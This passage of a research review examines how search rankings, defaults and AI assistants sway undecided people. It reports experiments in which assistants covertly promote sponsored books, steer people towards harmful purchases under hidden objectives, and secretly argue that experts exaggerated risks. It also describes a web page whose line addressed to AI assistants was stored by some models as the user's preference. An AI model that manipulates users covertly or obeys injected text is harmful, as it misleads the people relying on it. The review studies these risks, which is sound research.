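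The figure probably comes from the 2015 paper, which notes that nearly 25% of national elections end with a margin under 3%. For search rankings to have decided one of these elections, Google's results would have had to favour the eventual winner strongly enough to make up the difference. Epstein and Robertson suggest that rankings could favour a candidate without anyone intending it, since popular pages tend to rise, but their experiments did not examine Google's rankings. With the formula's example inputs, controlling a 3% margin would also require a VMP of 37.5%, the value they found when Americans judged Australian politicians. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, from Epstein's group, still summarises the 2015 experiments as shifting "between 20% and 80% of undecided voters".

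### The 2017 replication and its warnings

In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (2017), Epstein, Robertson and colleagues repeated the experiment with 3,600 people from 39 countries, although 86% of the participants were American. The candidates were David Cameron and Ed Miliband, then competing to become Britain's prime minister. Among the 1,200 people who received no warning, VMP was 39.0%, close to the 37.1% in the earlier online experiment. The favoured candidate gained 19 percentage points.

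Another 1,200 people saw a banner above the results. For the biased groups, it warned that the rankings favoured one candidate and named that candidate. VMP fell to 22.1% (11 points). The last 1,200 saw the banner and a label beside each result showing whom it favoured. This reduced VMP to 13.8% (6.5 points), about a third of the effect without warnings. They clicked more on results further down the list, where the pages favouring the other candidate were.

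The share who noticed the bias rose from 8.1% without a warning to 21.5% with the banner and 23.4% with the labels. Without a warning, those who noticed moved further towards the favoured candidate than the rest, with a VMP of 67.9% compared with 36.8%. Epstein and colleagues suggest that these people took the bias as a sign of the candidate's merit. However, the researchers could not randomly assign who noticed, and people who read more of the slanted pages may have been more likely both to notice the slant and to believe it.

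Epstein and colleagues report that only alternating the results, one for Cameron and then one for Miliband, eliminated the effect. This is partly true by definition, because an alternating list favours neither candidate. Even so, without warnings, 23% of the people who saw the alternating list changed their vote, compared with 26% of those who saw a biased list. In the alternating group the changes nearly cancelled out, leaving Miliband with a gain of 3 points, while in the biased groups most of the changes went the same way. Many of these people would have changed their vote whichever list they saw, and the ranking mainly determined which candidate they switched to.

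The researchers describe their results as an upper bound. They used the most one-sided pages they could find and participants who were unlikely to have strong opinions about British politicians. Participants also saw a single list of results for a query they could not change, and were told not to use another search engine.

### Why the top of the list matters

A high position could persuade people in two ways. They might trust a page more because it ranks first. Or they might open only the first few links, read arguments for one side and find them convincing.

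Epstein argues that the effect comes from trust. Most searches are for simple facts, and the right answer is nearly always at the top, so people learn to rely on the top results. In an experiment reprinted in his testimony, Epstein, Michael Lothringer and Vanessa Zankich first had 551 American voters look up facts. For some, the answer was always in the first result, while for others it was never in the first two. In a later search about political candidates, voting preferences moved 34.6% towards the favoured candidate in the first group and 17.1% in the second. This fits the trust explanation, but the second group had also just learned to look further down the list, so they may have read more pages favouring the other candidate. The comparison includes only the 355 people who answered every factual question correctly, so the groups may differ in other ways despite random assignment.

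Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021), an independent team, tried to separate the two explanations in *This Is Not What We Ordered*. They recruited people with mild views on one of five topics, such as whether zoos should exist, and analysed data from 364 of them. Each person saw ten results, five for each side, in an order with little, moderate or extreme bias. In most earlier studies, one side had a majority of the results on the first page, so people who read only that page saw more arguments for that side. Here, anyone who looked through the whole page saw the same number of results for each side.

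About 70% of participants changed their opinion by at least one point on a seven-point scale, but the degree of ranking bias did not significantly affect how far they moved. A Bayesian analysis found the data 8.6 times as likely if ranking had no effect as if it had one. This result is weaker than it looks because the main test counted movement towards the top results and movement away from them equally. It could therefore miss steering that changed only the direction of movement, as in the 2017 replication.

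In an unplanned analysis, Draws and colleagues found signs that the most biased lists moved people's attitudes towards the side ranked first. People who saw the supporting pages first became 0.50 points more favourable on average, and those who saw the opposing pages first became 0.17 points less favourable. Supporting pages made up 74% of the pages opened by people who saw them first, compared with 32% for those who saw the opposing pages first. Across the whole experiment, people tended to move towards whichever side they had read more about. Among the 77 who opened equal numbers of pages from each side, the order made no detectable difference. These results suggest that rankings influence attitudes mostly by determining what people read.

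*Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024) reports an experiment in which participants saw up to ten results in either the most or the least biased order. The degree of bias helped predict how their opinions changed only when they clicked through to an article. The shopping experiment with sponsored books also found no effect from ranked placement alone.

If reading is what matters, an assistant could be more persuasive than a ranked list, because it presents the argument without a click. A search page with an answer box, which displays a single answer above the links, comes close to this. In the first experiment of *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, also from Epstein's group, VMP was 48.7% with a box and 44.1% without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who saw the box opened fewer links, 3.4 on average instead of 4.3. The biased list already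 swayed many people by itself, so the experiment shows what a box adds to a biased ranking, not the effect of a biased answer alone.

### Do undecided people move further?

None of Epstein's experiments included a comparison group of people with firm opinions. In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li (2024) extended the work to artificial intelligence, fracking and whether people are born gay, using 1,137 Americans. Support for the view the search results favoured rose by 25.0%, 30.9% and 17.8% respectively, in relative terms. But they excluded anyone who said at the start that they had strong beliefs about the topic.

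Even participants who qualified as undecided quickly formed preferences. In the 2017 replication, participants rated their voting intention from −5 to +5 after reading a short biography of each candidate. The average ratings were near zero, but their spread implies that a typical participant was about three points from the middle. This fits the idea that people construct preferences when asked for them. It also means that the search results often had to change an impression that participants had just formed.

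The closest thing to a comparison is between the fourth and fifth experiments. Americans who didn't know the candidates moved about 19 points, while Indians in the middle of a campaign moved about 4. The Indian participants rated their familiarity with the three candidates at 7.7 to 8.5 out of 10, and 58% chose Modi when asked before the search how they would vote. Many of them may not have been truly undecided.

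The gap remains when the results are converted into utility in the logit model. The American lists gave an average push of about 0.8, and the Indian ones between 0.1 and 0.3. But a push of 0.8 would move a group split between firm supporters and firm opponents by only about 4 points, which is about what happened in India. So the Indian voters may have been less suggestible, or equally suggestible but mostly too far from indifference to change their vote. The experiments also differed in country, number of candidates and choice of web pages. Epstein and Robertson say they had a limited understanding of Indian politics when they first chose the pages. VMP was 9.5% before a local consultant adjusted the rankings and 12.3% afterward.

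Comparisons within each experiment give mixed results on whether people who know less about the candidates are easier to sway. In the fourth experiment, the VMP was 38.7% among people who knew little and 19.3% among those who knew more. In India the figures were 13.7% and 10.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. In the 2017 replication, people familiar with either candidate moved less when the list favoured Cameron but more when it favoured Miliband. Familiarity is also a poor measure of prior preference, since a person can know both candidates well and still be undecided.

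The 2015 paper's demographic results are even less reliable. The often quoted 80% is the VMP of moderate Republicans in the fourth experiment and, judging by its margin of error, reflects a rise from about 20 supporters to 36. The highest figure in India, 72.7% among unemployed men from Kerala, implies a rise from 11 supporters to 19. Zweig points out that anyone who examines enough small groups will find some extreme results by chance. Results also varied widely among people without political leanings, who might seem the best match for undecided users. The VMP was 58.3% for independents with no leaning in the United States and zero for employed women with no political ideology in India.

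Studies that include people with existing views also have to allow for those who stop reading. In *Navigating the Thin Line* (2024), researchers gave people balanced or biased search results on debated topics and accounted for each person's existing attitude. 19% of participants abandoned the search, probably because the results provoked them. An experiment that analyses only those who finish could make people with firm views look easier to sway than they are.

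Draws and colleagues cite one study that compared people with mild and strong attitudes. In it, White and Horvitz found that people with mild attitudes changed their minds more during a web search. This directly supports the hypothesis, though a ceiling effect among people with strong opinions could explain part of the difference.

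## Studies of defaults and people with weak preferences

Studies of defaults provide some evidence about people with firm preferences, which the search experiments lacked. A default, the option people get if they make no active choice, often has a large effect. But defaults had no detectable effect on environmental economists offered carbon offsets, or on low-income taxpayers who mostly planned to spend their refunds. These results fit the hypothesis that undecided people are easier to sway, although neither study measured preferences before setting the default. Some of the largest effects also come from people who already wanted the default option and had not got round to choosing it.

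### Why people keep the default

In some countries people become organ donors only if they sign up (opt-in), and in others they count as donors unless they object (opt-out). *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (Johnson and Goldstein, 2003) reported consent rates of 4% to 28% in opt-in countries and 86% to nearly 100% in opt-out countries. Because countries differ in many other ways, Johnson and Goldstein also ran an online experiment that varied the default. In the experiment, 42% of people agreed to be donors when they had to opt in, 82% when they had to opt out, and 79% when there was no default.

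Compared with the neutral question, the opt-in default lowered consent by 37 percentage points, while the opt-out default raised it by only 3. If the groups were otherwise alike, the opt-in default lost the consent of nearly half of the people who would have agreed, and the opt-out default gained the consent of about one in seven of those who would have refused. The refusers may have held firmer views, but the percentages can't show whether they did. Consent is also only one step towards a transplant. The review *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019) describes opt-out rules as one of many factors that determine how many organs people donate.

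Psychologists usually give three reasons why defaults work. Suppose an assistant has already put the sponsor's watch in Ben's shopping basket:

- **Effort.** Keeping the watch takes no work, whereas replacing it means searching again.
- **Implied endorsement.** Ben assumes that whoever chose the watch thinks it is right for him.
- **Endowment.** Ben starts to think of the watch as his, and judges the others by what he would lose if he gave it up.

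The effort of switching can't fully explain why defaults influence people. Löfgren, Martinsson and colleagues (2012) point out in *Are experienced people affected by a pre-set default option* that switching took almost no effort in the online organ donation experiment, yet the default still had a large effect.

The three mechanisms should work differently on different kinds of undecided people. Indifferent people have little reason to bother switching, and uninformed people can reasonably treat the default as advice. A default that relies on effort alone should have less influence on people who care about the decision but have no settled preference, because they may be willing to make the effort to switch.

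### How large the effect is

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 results from experiments with 73,675 people. On average, making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations, or about 27 percentage points in yes-or-no choices. Forty-six results were significantly positive, ten were not significant and two were significantly negative. Chance explained only about 2% of the variation between results.

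The 27 points are the difference between opt-in and opt-out defaults, because the analysis included only studies that compared the two. Measuring how far a sponsor's default moves Ben would require a comparison with an assistant that sets no default, and the organ donation experiment shows that this comparison can produce a very different figure.

Defaults affected consumer choices more than other choices, and there were signs that they affected environmental choices less. Jachimowicz and colleagues suggest that people may hold their preferences about products less strongly. They think the strength of a person's preference likely changes how much a default affects them, but the studies contained too little data on it to test this.

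Two trained raters judged how much each of the three mechanisms (endorsement, endowment and effort) was at work in each study. Defaults had larger effects where the raters saw more endorsement or endowment, but effort made no difference. This may be because switching was about equally easy in most of the studies. By contrast, Chile once required anyone opting out of organ donation to provide a notarised statement. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* (2023) covers many kinds of intervention and found that those that changed the effort involved had the largest average effect, at 0.52 standard deviations compared with 0.28 overall.

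*The Limits of Defaults* (2021) reports four experiments in which defaults had more influence when people had to decide quickly, and little or none when they had longer. In *Framing the Default* (2024), where participants answered questions about changing jobs and taking medication, the effect was weak or absent.

### The dispute over publication bias

Defaults are one kind of nudge, a change in how choices are presented that leaves all the options available. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens and colleagues, 2022) combined 447 results on nudges and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, as well as a moderate bias towards publishing positive results. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) described the bias as severe and reported an average of 0.04 after correcting for it.

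For nudges that alter the structure of a choice, such as defaults, correcting for publication bias reduced the average effect from 0.58 to 0.12, with plausible values from 0 to 0.43. On this measure, the evidence did not favour either an average effect or none. When Maier and colleagues kept only the most precise result from each study, the estimate was 0.23, and the data were about three times as likely if such nudges have an average effect as if they have none. *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) also corrected for publication bias and reached the conclusion stated in its title.

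The correction depends on assumptions about unpublished results. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that the method assumes the true effects are spread symmetrically around their average. About 91% of the published effects are positive, so an average near zero implies that a great many negative results are missing. Another possibility is that most nudges do almost nothing, a few work well and hardly any backfire.

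This is a reasonable objection, but the essay's own figures are less persuasive. It reports that the positive effects average between 0.26 and 0.44 even in the critics' models. The positive effects in any set scattered around zero will have a positive average, so this doesn't show that nudges usually work. The category of nudges is also very broad. The largest effect in the collection, 3.08 standard deviations, came from a study in which a cafeteria served bigger portions and customers ate more.

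In this dispute, the evidence for defaults holds up better than the evidence for most other nudges. When Jachimowicz and colleagues checked their own collection of studies for bias, they found signs that studies with larger effects were missing, although they warn that such checks are unreliable when results vary this much. Both sides accept that effects differ greatly between studies, and differences in what people already wanted could partly explain this.

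### People who know the subject or have plans

Löfgren and colleagues tested a default on people who should know the subject well. In 2008, environmental economists registering online for a conference in Gothenburg could pay €10 if travelling from within Europe, or €40 from elsewhere, to offset the emissions from their flight. The website randomly preselected paying, preselected not paying, or required a choice. Of the 240 people in the study, 43.2% paid when paying was the default, 39.3% when not paying was the default, and 46.8% when there was no default. The differences were not statistically significant.

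With about 80 people per group, the 4-point gap between the two defaults has a margin of error of about 15 points. The true effect was probably smaller than the 27-point average, but it could still have been substantial. The study also had no inexperienced group, so the conclusion that experience weakens defaults depends on a comparison with other studies. Some of the economists may have understood offsets well without having decided whether to buy one.

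Defaults affect some people who buy carbon offsets. *Large but Diminishing Effects of Climate Action Nudges under Rising Costs* (Berger et al., 2022) studied customers of an offsetting website who used a slider to choose how fast to compensate for a flight. For a flight from Zurich to Los Angeles, immediate compensation through cleaner fuel cost about €417, while planting trees, which take 20 years to absorb the emissions, cost about €13. According to ENN's *Default options facilitate faster carbon offsetting in air travel*, a preset slider position led many customers to choose faster and more expensive compensation, though fewer did so as the price gap widened. These customers had presumably decided to offset before they reached the slider, but they may have been much less sure how fast to do it.

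*When a Nudge Isn't Enough* (Bronchetti, Dee and colleagues, 2013), the tax refund study, is more directly about plans. It involved 259 low-income people who were getting free help with their tax returns near Philadelphia. Half received a form that would put about 10% of their refund into savings bonds unless they changed the amount. The others could write in an amount if they wanted bonds. About 9% of each group bought bonds. The results ruled out an effect larger than about 8 percentage points, whereas a well-known study of automatic enrolment in a workplace pension found a rise of 50 points.

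Bronchetti and colleagues think the default failed because people had already decided to spend their tax refunds. Only 17% of those who answered a question about their plans said they would save any of the refund, and nearly 70% reported trouble paying bills. The tax preparers also named existing plans as the main reason. The paper cites similar evidence from a British firm that set its default pension contribution at an unusually high 12% of pay, which only a quarter of employees kept.

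But the tax study did not test this explanation by comparing people with plans to people without them. The question about plans also came at the end of the session, after people had seen the form, and only 107 participants answered it. Another explanation is that people had to decide on the spot. Employees can put off leaving a pension plan for years, so procrastination can keep them in the default, but people filling in the tax form could not delay. Later work sometimes overlooks these limits. For example, *When in Doubt, Follow the Crowd?* (Venema, Kroese and colleagues, 2020) cites the study as showing that the default failed for people who planned to spend their refunds.

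A much larger experiment suggests that such people can be influenced. Grinstein-Weiss, Cryder and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Choice Architecture in Promoting Saving at Tax Time*, changed a screen in free tax software used by 646,116 people on low and moderate incomes. The new version listed savings accounts first and added a message about saving, but preselected nothing. The share who saved some of their refund rose from 8.4% to between 12.4% and 13.3%. The Philadelphia study could have missed a gain as small as these 4 to 5 points. In a follow-up, people imagined getting a $1,000 refund, and the new layout alone raised the share who saved from 18% to 41%. The effect may have been larger because nobody needed the imaginary money for bills, or because the participants came from a different group.

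### Studies that take preferences into account

Venema and colleagues review the few studies that looked at what people wanted. In one, researchers rearranged small, medium and large cups of sugary drinks to encourage people to take the smallest. People with a strong health goal chose small cups and thirsty people chose larger ones, with or without the rearrangement. Both groups had clear preferences, but only the thirsty people resisted the rearrangement. The health-conscious people showed a ceiling effect, because they were already choosing small cups. The same problem affects a study in which a default encouraging guests to reuse their towels had less effect on people who already cared about the environment.

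In a third study, an organisation made double-sided printing the default, and paper use fell by 15%. More than half of the people there had no clear preference between single- and double-sided printing. That fits the hypothesis, but the 15% is a total for everyone, so it doesn't show who changed their behaviour.

Venema and colleagues' own experiments used a different nudge, a bar showing what other people had supposedly chosen. In the first, 255 people classified colours as blue or green, and the bar influenced their answers for shades in between. The bar never contradicted the obvious answer for a clear blue or green, so the experiment did not test whether it could sway people who were sure. In the second, 97 people decided whether to buy meat products. The nudge steered choices in both experiments, so people who are indifferent and people who are torn can both follow one. Judging by how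 directly participants moved the mouse to their answer, it seemed to make deciding easier only for those who were torn about eating meat.

Defaults can have a huge effect on people who already want the default option but have not acted on it, which complicates the idea that defaults work mainly on the undecided. The review *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026) concludes that susceptibility to nudges depends on whether the person already wanted the nudged option. Many employees want to save for retirement but never fill in the form, and Columbia Business School cites figures showing that 85% of Americans supported organ donation while 28% had signed a donor card. The 50-point rise in pension enrolment is therefore poor evidence of how far a default would move Ben, who has no such existing preference.

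A better test would first measure people's preferences, then randomly assign them to one default, the opposite default or, as Jachimowicz and colleagues recommend, no default.

### When an assistant picks the option

A recommendation in a chat resembles a default in some ways. If the assistant names one watch and links to it, buying that watch is the easiest thing to do, and the answer looks like advice from someone who has compared the alternatives. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite research in which defaults worked less well on people who distrusted whoever had set them. Hiding a sponsorship deal would keep that distrust from arising. But the recommendation is not literally a default, because a user who does nothing gets no watch. The user also has less reason to feel that the watch is already theirs, and can ask what else is available.

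A user without a prior preference may not know that there is anything to ask. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) tested what happens when an assistant has saved a note that the user prefers short answers. The test covered five inexpensive models and 100 everyday decisions, 20 of which depended on the user's own priorities, such as whether to buy term or whole life insurance. An assistant counted as deciding for the user only if two other AI models agreed that it had picked an option without laying out the trade-off.

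When the memory contained only facts about the user's situation, the models decided for the user in 0% to 3% of answers. Cahyono then added the line "Prefers short, simple answers" to the memory. In another version, the user had earlier asked the assistant to summarise a web page that included a line addressed to AI assistants, claiming that the user wanted very short answers and no warnings. Some models saved this as the user's own preference.

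| Model | Decided for the user, with a stored preference for short answers | Decided for the user, after the web page |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 38% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33% | 95% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 15% | 0% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 10% | 38% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3% | 0% |

Each percentage comes from 40 answers, so the 3% is a single answer. When asked whether to take the train or fly to Edinburgh with two young children, Gemini simply told the user to take the train, citing the carbon footprint and the children. A preference for short answers does not show how much someone cares about emissions, cost or travel time. Across all 100 decisions, between 78% and 96% of the answers given under the stored preference that left out something important gave no sign of the omission.

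This shows how a preference about style can leave a user with one option where they would otherwise have seen the case for two. It was not steering, because the models had no sponsor and no instruction to favour an option. Even so, a user torn between the options loses the comparison they needed, and an uninformed user may never learn that the choice depended on their priorities. Cahyono did not test human users. When GPT-6 Luna played the user, it made harmful or uninformed plans about equally often in nearly all conditions, perhaps because it could supply the missing information from its own knowledge.

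The problem is partly fixable. Cahyono had the models list the essential points before looking at the user's profile, then write a short answer that included them. In a version where the user was also described as anxious and asked for a simple answer, this reduced the rate at which DeepSeek decided for the user from 60% to 15%, and Haiku's rate from 40% to 0%.

An AI agent that shops for a user comes closer to setting a true default, because the user may get whatever it picks unless they step in. Defaults can also sway the agent. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), agents that operate web pages chose a preselected product about 92% of the time when they did not reason first, and 86% of the time when they reasoned at length. Preselection made all six models more likely to choose the product. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following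 in collective-action* (2026) tested models in games where they chose a number from 0 to 30 and one value was already filled in. The prompts ranged from neutral ones, which noted that the model could change the value, to ones that presented it as the system's recommendation. According to the title, this framing governs whether models follow the default.

If Ana tells an agent which brand to buy, the agent can check the shop's preselected watch against her instruction. It has no such reason to look further when Ben asks for "a running watch". The two experiments measured what the agents chose, so it is still unknown how often people like Ben would notice and reverse the purchase.

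## Experiments with AI assistants on purchases and practical decisions

A search page can put one product first, but an assistant can also describe every option in its own words and answer objections. Since 2024, several teams have tested what happens when an assistant does this for a hidden sponsor. The assistants changed many people's choices when told to persuade, but few when they only placed the sponsored product first. Almost no one in these experiments started with a particular product in mind, so the results show how much assistants can influence undecided people but give little evidence about whether they would influence decided people less.

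### Sponsored books on a search page and in a chat

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* reports the most detailed of these experiments, which Francesco Salvi, Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro of Princeton University ran in early 2026. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles priced between $3 and $10. Participants expected to receive the book they chose.

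The researchers' software marked one book in every five as sponsored, at random. People who ignored the promotion would therefore pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time, and this figure takes the place of a control group. There were five groups of about 400 people:

- **Search placement.** People used an ordinary search page with ten results at a time, and the two sponsored books came first.
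- **Chat placement.** An assistant showed five books at a time, with the sponsored one first, and used the catalogue's own descriptions.
- **Persuasion.** The assistant wrote the descriptions itself. Its instructions told it to push people strongly towards the sponsored book and never to mention the sponsorship.
- **Persuasion with labels.** The researchers warned people that the assistant would promote some books, and each of those books carried a "Sponsored" label.
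- **Concealed persuasion.** The instructions also told the assistant to be subtle, so that people would not notice any bias.

Each assistant ran on one of five leading models of the time: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Qwen3 235B. Afterwards, the researchers asked people whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, towards which books. Detection accuracy is the share of the books a person named that were sponsored. People who had noticed no bias scored zero.

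| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed bias | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion with labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

When the assistant tried to persuade people, they chose sponsored books three times as often as chance would predict. Of those who would otherwise have chosen a different book, about half took a sponsored one, and about a quarter did when the assistant also tried to be subtle. The five models did not differ reliably within any group, but with about 80 people per model, the experiment could have missed fairly large differences.

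### Why first place did so little

First place on the search page made no detectable difference. The 22.4% is within the margin of error of the 20% expected by chance, and that margin rules out a gain of more than about 7 points. First place in the chat beat chance by only 7 points, and the two placement groups did not differ reliably.

In the experiments on the search engine manipulation effect, ranking had much more influence, gaining a candidate 16 to 21 points among Americans judging Australian politicians. One likely reason is that nearly all the top results in those experiments favoured the same candidate. A shopper can look over five or ten book descriptions in a minute, and putting one book first does not stop them from reading about the others. This fits the evidence that rankings work mainly by determining what people read. The participants also differed, since regular readers with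 no title in mind still know which kinds of book they enjoy, whereas the Americans had barely heard of the politicians.

An assistant that writes the descriptions influences what people read about every option, including those it steers them away from. In the logit model, being listed first in the chat gives an option a push of about 0.4, compared with 1.0 for concealed persuasion and 1.8 for ordinary persuasion. The biased search results about Australian politicians gave a push of about 0.8.

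An older experiment found an effect closer to that of the search results. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), 528 people in Britain talked to an assistant based on GPT-4 about two novels by Haruki Murakami, then said which they would buy. The assistant favoured *Norwegian Wood* with some people and *Kafka on the Shore* with the others. The share choosing a given novel differed by 36 percentage points between the two groups, about the same as the 37-point difference between opposite search lists in the Australian experiment. Since no group had a neutral assistant, the effect of steering in one direction was perhaps half of the 36 points.

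That is less than half the effect of persuasion in the Princeton experiment, but the gap doesn't show that newer models are better at persuasion. Werner and colleagues told participants that the assistant served a seller who preferred to sell certain books, and told the assistant not to lie. About 61% of participants realised that the assistant was steering them, and even they tended to choose the book it favoured.

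### Praise for one book, faint praise for the rest

The Princeton researchers also examined how the assistants persuaded users. They listed eleven tactics and had three AI models check every book description for each one, counting a tactic only when all three agreed. They then compared the descriptions of sponsored and unsponsored books within each conversation.

In the persuasion group, the assistants used superlatives or emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for other books, and linked them to the reader's tastes 65 points more often. Their descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer. They gave caveats and warnings 55 points more often for the other books, and flat descriptions that offered no reason to be interested 42 points more often. The assistants rarely made plainly false claims.

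Playing down the other books predicted the choice of a sponsored book better than praising the sponsored book did. Readers were about 21 percentage points more likely to choose a sponsored book when the assistant gave caveats only for the unsponsored books than when it treated all books alike. The difference was 19 points for describing the unsponsored books flatly and 12 for linking the sponsored book to the reader's tastes. Praise had no detectable link with readers' choices, but the assistants praised nearly every sponsored book, which left almost no conversations without praise for comparison. The assistants also chose their tactics during the conversation, so a reader who showed interest in a sponsored book may have prompted more use of a tactic and been more likely to choose the book anyway.

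If playing down the alternatives works, it may work especially well on uninformed users like Ben, who can't know that a watch he has never heard of deserved more than one dull sentence. None of the experiments tested whether uninformed users are more susceptible to it.

Users with no preference for a particular product often still have general tastes, and an assistant can use a taste to argue for either option. One participant in Werner and colleagues' study said they liked fantasy and crime novels. The assistant, which was promoting the realistic *Norwegian Wood*, admitted that *Kafka on the Shore* was closer to fantasy but suggested that realism would be "a refreshing contrast". When the participant said they were open to new things, the assistant praised their adventurous spirit and recommended *Norwegian Wood* again. Another participant preferred stories about characters to magical ones,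 so the same novel was an obvious match.

### What labels and concealment changed

The share of people choosing a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 55.5% with labels and an advance warning, a difference that could be due to chance. The margin of error ranges from a 15-point reduction to a 4-point increase. The experiment therefore can't show that labels do nothing, but even with a 15-point reduction, people would have chosen sponsored books more than twice as often as they would by chance. Another small weakness is that the researchers ran the labelled and concealed groups about two weeks after the other three, so they did not randomly assign who saw labels.

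With the labels, the assistant still praised sponsored books and played down the others about as much as it had without them, and it occasionally presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality. The researchers suggest that people saw the labels without connecting them to what the assistant was telling them. That would explain why only 40% of this group reported bias. But the question asked about "bias", and some people who saw the labels may not have considered an open advertisement biased.

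Tang and Shin (2026), in *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, describe an experiment in which 179 people did everyday tasks with a chatbot. One version had no advertisements, another included unlabelled advertisements, and a third labelled them. For example, if someone asked for a diet and exercise plan, the versions with advertisements might recommend a particular calorie-tracking app. Half of the people who received labelled advertisements said they had not noticed any advertising language. Many participants preferred the answers with advertisements and found them friendlier, even though the advertisements made the chatbot 3% to 4% worse at many tasks.

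Many also said the chatbot had influenced their decisions. These self-reports are weaker evidence than the book choices, but the diet example shows how easily an advertisement can fit into an undecided user's request.

Asking the assistant to hide its intent had a larger effect than labels. It reduced the share of people choosing a sponsored book by about 20 points, mainly because the assistants tried less hard to persuade them. Differences in tactics statistically accounted for 12 of the 20 points. The assistants still played down the other books, but less. The gap between sponsored and other books in the share of flat descriptions shrank from 42 points to 8, and sponsored descriptions were now only 29 words longer than the rest.

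An assistant therefore seems to lose some, but not all, of its influence when its persuasion is harder to notice. Under concealed persuasion, people chose sponsored books twice as often as expected by chance, yet the share who reported bias (14.6%) was statistically indistinguishable from the share on the search page (11.7%). The promotion on the search page had no detectable effect on choices. Ordinary persuasion also counts as covert influence, since the assistant never revealed the sponsorship and more than three-quarters of people in that group noticed no bias.

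### Whether people ended up worse off

After choosing a book, participants in the Princeton experiment could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no reliable differences between groups. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let people decide again. The share keeping their book fell by about 1 percentage point in the search group, 3 points in the chat placement group and 5 points in each of the three persuasion groups. In the ordinary persuasion group, about one in six people who had kept their book switched to the dollar.

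The researchers conclude that the assistants created real conviction, because people exposed to persuasion valued their books as much as everyone else did. That is a fair reading of the comparison, but most people in every group preferred a dollar to a book with an average price of about $7, so many may not have cared much which book they had picked.

The experiment also made serious harm unlikely. In the chats, the sponsored book was picked at random from the five closest matches to the reader's request, so on average it suited the reader about as well as the other four. A company that pays for promotion chooses which product to promote, and that product may be more expensive or worse than the alternatives.

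*The price of advice* (Zac and Gal, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment with real purchases that compared a traditional search with GPT, Gemini and a customised GPT that steered people towards more expensive products. People spent more with all three assistants than with the search, and most with the customised one. GPT and Gemini had no instruction to raise spending, so steering does not explain their effect. Zac and Gal attribute the extra spending to subtle differences in wording and to the assistants showing people more premium brands. It was not explained by people thinking the products were better.

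The clearest evidence of harm comes from *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an experiment in which 233 people played an imaginary user with a decision to make. Half made purchases, such as a fitness tracker, and the others dealt with emotional problems, such as a conflict with a friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. For the purchases, the harmful options were a product that probably did not exist, one that went over the user's budget, and one with a low price but a costly subscription.

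Participants rated all four options, talked to one of three assistants based on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. The first assistant was neutral and tried to help. The second had a hidden objective and a scoring system that gave it 100 points for selling a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other two harmful options, and none for the good one. The third had the same objective and a list of manipulation tactics.

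| Assistant | Purchases: shifted to a harmful option | Emotional problems: shifted to a harmful option |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden objective | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden objective and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

Some of these shifts were from one harmful option to another, which helps to explain why they were fairly common even with the neutral assistant. The list of tactics made no detectable difference. In Akbulut and colleagues' experiments on public policy, telling the model to use manipulative tactics also did not make it significantly more persuasive.

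Most people found the manipulative assistants helpful. Sabour and colleagues didn't ask whether the assistant had a hidden motive, but 13% of those making purchases brought it up themselves when the assistant had only the hidden objective, and 29% did when it also had the list of tactics. However, nobody was spending their own money, and the products had no brand names. People might examine a suspiciously cheap tracker more closely if they were about to pay for it.

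### A project nobody had heard of

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, invented a policy decision so that none of their 407 participants in Britain would have a prior view of it. In the scenario, a city called Harborview was considering a flood barrier called StormShield. A group of experts had identified risks in the project and recommended setting aside money for them, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100.

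They then asked questions of an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which had secret instructions to argue that the experts had exaggerated the risks, without openly disagreeing with them or recommending a decision. Of the 291 people who had approved the budget, 166 (57%) rejected it afterwards. Only 11 of the 116 who had rejected it switched to approving it. Overall approval fell from 71% to 33%.

Average confidence in the experts fell much less, from 67 to 60. So a small change in opinion can accompany a large change in decisions, perhaps because many people had been only slightly in favour. An assistant might therefore look much less influential in an experiment that measures opinions on a scale than in one that measures decisions.

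Some of these people might have changed their minds without the assistant. This can't be ruled out, because no comparison group decided twice without talking to one. The assistant also sent the last message, and its standard answer ended by encouraging people to reconsider the budget. Even so, the shift was so one-sided that second thoughts alone are unlikely to explain it.

Yazan and colleagues also varied the assistant's style. A warm version used greetings, praise and emojis. A tailored version explained its arguments through the participant's job, studies or hobbies. A third version did both, and a plain version did neither. All four versions used the same arguments.

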